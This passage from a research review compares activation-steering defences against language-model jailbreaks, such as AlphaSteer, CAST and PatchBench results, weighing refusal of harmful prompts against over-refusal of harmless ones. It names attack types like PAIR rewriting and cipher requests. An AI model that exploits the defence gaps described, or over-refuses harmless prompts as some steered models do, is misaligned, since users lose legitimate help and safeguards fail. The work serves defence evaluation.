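| | Utility | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | Jailbreaks refused | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 73.0 |
| | Utility | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 | 25.3 |

These are the averages printed in the paper. Some of those for Llama are slightly lower than the individual results imply.

Defence was 1 to 8 points lower with the gate than with the fixed vector, and utility was 38 to 60 points higher. Requests in cipher accounted for most of the drop in defence on Llama. Llama's utility was slightly higher with the gate than without steering, but only because it solved four more mathematics problems out of 200.

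The paper also states that AlphaSteer did better than the other methods on every type of jailbreak, but this is true only of the averages. On Qwen, for example, CAST refused 99 per cent of the prompts from PAIR, while AlphaSteer refused 88 per cent. In a PAIR attack, one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another.

The fixed vector damaged the three models in different ways. Llama answered only 4 per cent of the harmless-sounding questions but still solved 65 per cent of the school mathematics problems. Qwen answered 71.6 per cent of the questions but solved only 1 per cent of the problems. Widespread refusal would explain Llama's results but not Qwen's. The XSTest judge counted any direct attempt as an answer, however inaccurate, so Qwen was probably still trying to answer but writing poor or incoherent text. Its win rate on general instructions fell from 50 to 4.5 per cent,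 which fits this explanation.

A smaller λ would have left the fixed vector with more utility and less defence, so a comparison at one strength could exaggerate the gate's benefit. Sheng and colleagues therefore also varied λ. With the fixed vector, utility fell as refusals of jailbreaks rose, but with the gate it stayed nearly level, so the gate's advantage doesn't depend on a single choice of λ.

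Fine-tuning Llama to refuse, using the same amount of data, took 20 minutes and produced a defence success rate of 68.6 per cent and a utility score of 56.9. Fitting AlphaSteer took 90 seconds. AlphaSteer also raised refusals of harmful prompts from 58 to 98 per cent on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and from 63 to 94 per cent on the 3-billion-parameter model, while utility fell by less than two points. Against an attack that had full access to the defence, Llama's defence success rate was 57.5 per cent unsteered, 79.5 per cent with fixed r and 95.5 per cent with the gate.

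### CAST and AdaSteer on mathematics

CAST's low utility in the table comes mainly from mathematics, where all three models scored zero on both benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues plotted the number that CAST compares with its threshold and found that most mathematics questions fell on the side that triggers steering. CAST adds the full vector to every prompt on that side, so a misplaced threshold can make a model fail at a whole subject.

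Kwon and colleagues found the same collapse. CAST cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 74.6 to 0.4 per cent, and Qwen's from 82.9 to 1.1 per cent. AdaSteer's effect varied more between the two models, reducing Llama's accuracy only to 71.8 per cent but Qwen's to 7.4 per cent.

However, a threshold doesn't always cause this collapse. *PatchBench* chose CAST's threshold on a validation set that included harmless prompts closely resembling harmful ones. CAST then lowered the scores of four models by 0.1 to 3.4 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that includes mathematics. This suggests that the threshold failed in the other experiments because the prompts used to set it were too unlike mathematics questions.

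A gate can also preserve utility by steering few prompts, including few of those that need it. The gate in ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues' own method, averages the cosine similarity between the activation and r over all layers and steers only when the average is positive. Mathematics scores stayed within one point of the unsteered models' scores. But the gate selects prompts whose activations already point towards refusal, and successful jailbreaks often don't produce such activations. On Llama, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 93.5 to 92.3 per cent. This is acceptable for ALTSTEER, which aims to make refusals more helpful by adding safe alternatives, but it would not be for a jailbreak defence.

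### PatchBench: prompts that the models had answered

*PatchBench*, by researchers at École Polytechnique and the French defence ministry's AI agency, independently tests AlphaSteer. It starts from harmful prompts that a particular model is known to have answered. For each of eight models, another language model ranked the harmful answers by how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions, and the researchers then selected 50 by hand. They tested the steering methods on four of these models and later on a fifth, the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-Scout.

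Each of a model's 50 prompts has 29 variants, written by Mistral Large:

- 19 harmful variants with the same intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, including any list of answer options
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its harmful words

The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, the original and its 19 variants, that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the correction score followed by the preservation score.

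| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
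| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

The unsteered correction scores are above zero because a model that answers a harmful prompt may still refuse a paraphrase of it.

On the first four models, AlphaSteer's preservation rate on harmless prompts was 26 to 66 points higher than the fixed vector's. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was slightly lower on Qwen and Llama, 17 points lower on Mistral, and 21 points lower on Gemma. AlphaSteer had the highest average of the two scores on Qwen and Llama, and AdaSteer had the highest on the other three models.

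The pattern reverses on Llama-4-Scout, where AlphaSteer corrected the most harmful prompts but preserved the fewest harmless ones, while the fixed vector preserved nearly all the harmless ones. The fixed vector may have been weaker on this model, since a small λ reduces refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Because each method was tested at only one strength, these results can't show whether AlphaSteer would still preserve fewer harmless prompts at an equal correction score.

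The fixed vector in *PatchBench* differs from AlphaSteer's r, so the gap between the two methods combines the effect of the gate with that of the different vector. *PatchBench* paired 100 harmless prompts with a refusal and with a compliant reply, then took the main direction in which the activations on the two replies differed. AlphaSteer's r is computed from activations at the last token of harmful prompts alone.

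CAST is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same vector as the fixed method, at the same strength. Adding its yes-or-no gate raised the preservation score by 16 to 48 points on the first four models and lowered the correction score by 7 to 29 points. So a gate alone can prevent much of the over-refusal, although this one also missed many harmful prompts.

Small differences in the table mean little, because individual scores moved by up to 10 points when the researchers used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large to write the variants. AlphaSteer's correction score rose from 73.2 to 82.6 on Mistral and fell from 65.8 to 57.9 on Gemma. The averages over four models hardly changed. AlphaSteer's preservation score on Llama was also stable, at a low 73.8 with one set of variants and 73.2 with the other.

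### Why AlphaSteer refused harmless prompts with a familiar structure

On Llama, AlphaSteer lowered the preservation score by 23 points. Almost all of the drop came from prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, while the model refused few additional prompts that merely reused harmful words. Each kind makes up half of the score, so Llama newly refused perhaps 40 per cent or more of the structurally similar prompts.

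The format mismatch described earlier could explain this. The harmful activations came from *PatchBench* prompts, some of which include answer options or other scaffolding that may be rare in the benign prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot.

Suppose two coordinates remain after projection, one for harmful content and one for structure, and every harmful training prompt is at (1, 2). With a negligible penalty, the fit gives w = (0.2, 0.4), so these prompts have a gate of 1. A harmless prompt with the same structure, at (0, 2), has a gate of 0.8, while a harmful request in plain wording, at (1, 0), has a gate of only 0.2. The fit puts more weight on structure because structure is the larger feature in the harmful prompts, and the training data has no harmless prompts with the same structure to reduce that weight.

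This may not be the whole explanation. CAST and AdaSteer also had their lowest preservation scores on Llama among the first four models, and neither uses AlphaSteer's projection. Each model has its own test prompts, so the Llama set may be harder. Mistral Large, which wrote the variants, was also instructed to leave answer options unchanged when altering a question. If it did this for harmless variants too, some would pair a harmless question with the original harmful options, and refusing those would be less clearly a mistake.

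General benchmarks don't detect this kind of over-refusal. AlphaSteer's smallest loss on MMLU, 2.5 points, was on Llama, where it preserved the fewest harmless prompts. The mismatch is clearer for CAST, which lost 0.07 points on MMLU but 26 points of preservation on the same model. MMLU's exam questions rarely resemble jailbreaks. Evaluators also often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model can rank the letters correctly even if it would refuse to answer in words.

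### Reducing toxicity with little data

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compares a fixed mean-difference vector with the same vector under its logistic gate, and also with AlphaSteer and CAST. The task is to make a model's continuations less toxic, not to induce refusal. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU by more than 3 per cent of its original value. Applying the same limits to every method makes the comparison fairer than using arbitrary strengths. The table gives the toxicity of the continuations as a percentage.

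| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed mean difference | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Fixed mean difference with the DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The logistic gate improved on the fixed vector for all three models, while AlphaSteer did so only for the smaller Qwen. AlphaSteer was at a disadvantage because the training sets of 32 sentences are too small for its projection. The result doesn't apply directly to refusal steering with thousands of benign prompts, but it suggests using a fixed vector or a logistic gate when data are scarce.

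### Extending the fit to images

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the projection and ridge fit to models that accept images. Its method, NullSteer, defends against images altered to make the model answer harmful requests. Each harmful example has its own target, an activation recorded when the model refuses a request accompanied by the same image. Because the targets differ, the fitted matrix can vary both the direction and the amount of steering.

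NullSteer also adds a third term to the objective,

β‖ΔPH − V‖²

where each column of V is the part of an activation that comes from the most influential regions of the altered image. Zhu and colleagues describe the term as suppressing these harmful directions, but minimising it pulls the added vectors towards V. Their closed-form solution doesn't match the objective either. Setting the gradient to zero gives

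Δ = (R + βV)HᵀP((1 + β)PHHᵀP + αP)⁺

whereas the paper has no factor of 1 + β and uses a penalty of α + β. Anyone reimplementing the method should check both points against the code.

The ablation also leaves the sign of V unclear. On MiniGPT-4, jailbreaks succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time without any of the three terms, 8.4 per cent with the refusal targets and the penalty, and 8.6 per cent with V and the penalty. If V encodes what makes the attack work, adding more of it should make jailbreaks succeed more often. The code may therefore use the opposite sign from the paper, or a large shift in the activations in almost any direction may disrupt these attacks.

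With all three terms, NullSteer had a lower jailbreak success rate than ASTRA, an earlier adaptive steering method, on all three models and at all four levels of image distortion. The differences were only 0.5 to 2.5 points, and the test set had 110 text prompts. On MiniGPT-4 with the least restricted image distortions, the success rate was 53.6 per cent without a defence, 16.4 with a fixed refusal vector computed from text, 9.1 with ASTRA and 7.3 with NullSteer. Scores on three utility benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the unsteered models' scores.

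These results show that a fitted matrix can work on images, but they don't isolate the gate's effect, because the fixed vector came from text and NullSteer's targets came from altered images. Utility stopped improving once the projection used about eight benign activations, whereas AlphaSteer needed thousands. Altered images may be much easier to distinguish from ordinary inputs than harmful text is from harmless text.

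### Why the results differ

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both AlphaSteer's main tests and *PatchBench*, and its results agree better than they first appear to. In the original tests, steering closed

(91.9 − 48.0) / (100 − 48.0) = 84 per cent

of the gap between the unsteered refusal rate and 100 per cent. The same calculation for *PatchBench* gives 82 per cent. The lower score in *PatchBench* is mostly due to its selection of prompts that the model had answered.

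The original tests and *PatchBench* differ mainly in their results on harmless prompts. AlphaSteer reduced Llama's answers on XSTest by 1.2 points but its preservation score by 23. XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process, are worded like harmful requests, and *PatchBench* also found little loss on harmless prompts of that kind. The original tests included no harmless prompts designed to copy the structure of a harmful one, so they would have missed the problem *PatchBench* found.

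Steering strength is an unlikely cause on Llama, since *PatchBench* tuned it separately and found the same magnitude, 0.5. (It lists the value as negative, presumably because the code subtracts the averages in the opposite order.) The choice of layers may matter more. *PatchBench* steered the middle half of each network, while Sheng and colleagues selected layers by how well the gate separated benign from harmful prompts.

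The choice of model also matters. AlphaSteer closed 98 per cent of the gap on Gemma 2 9B in the original tests but 58 per cent on Gemma 3 4B in *PatchBench*. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because AlphaSteer also did well on the smaller Llama models, though those results came from the original team's own prompts. Running both sets of prompts on both Gemma models would separate the effect of the model from that of the test, but no experiment has done this.

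Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. AlphaSteer, DSAS, ALTSTEER and NullSteer each compare well with other methods in the papers that introduced them. *PatchBench* does not introduce a steering method, which is a reason to give its rankings more weight, even though its prompts cover a narrower range of situations.

Finally, GPT-4o, the judge in the AlphaSteer tests, probably counted incoherent replies as successful defences, whereas WildGuard is more likely to label them as something other than refusals. That would lower the correction score but raise the preservation score, since a garbled reply to a harmless question would count as preserved. In a check of 202 replies, WildGuard also missed 11 of the 78 that human annotators considered refusals, so the correction scores are probably somewhat too low and the preservation scores too high. The fixed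 vector disrupts the text most, so it benefits most from a judge that accepts nonsense as refusal. Its 100 per cent defence rates are therefore less certain than its loss of utility.
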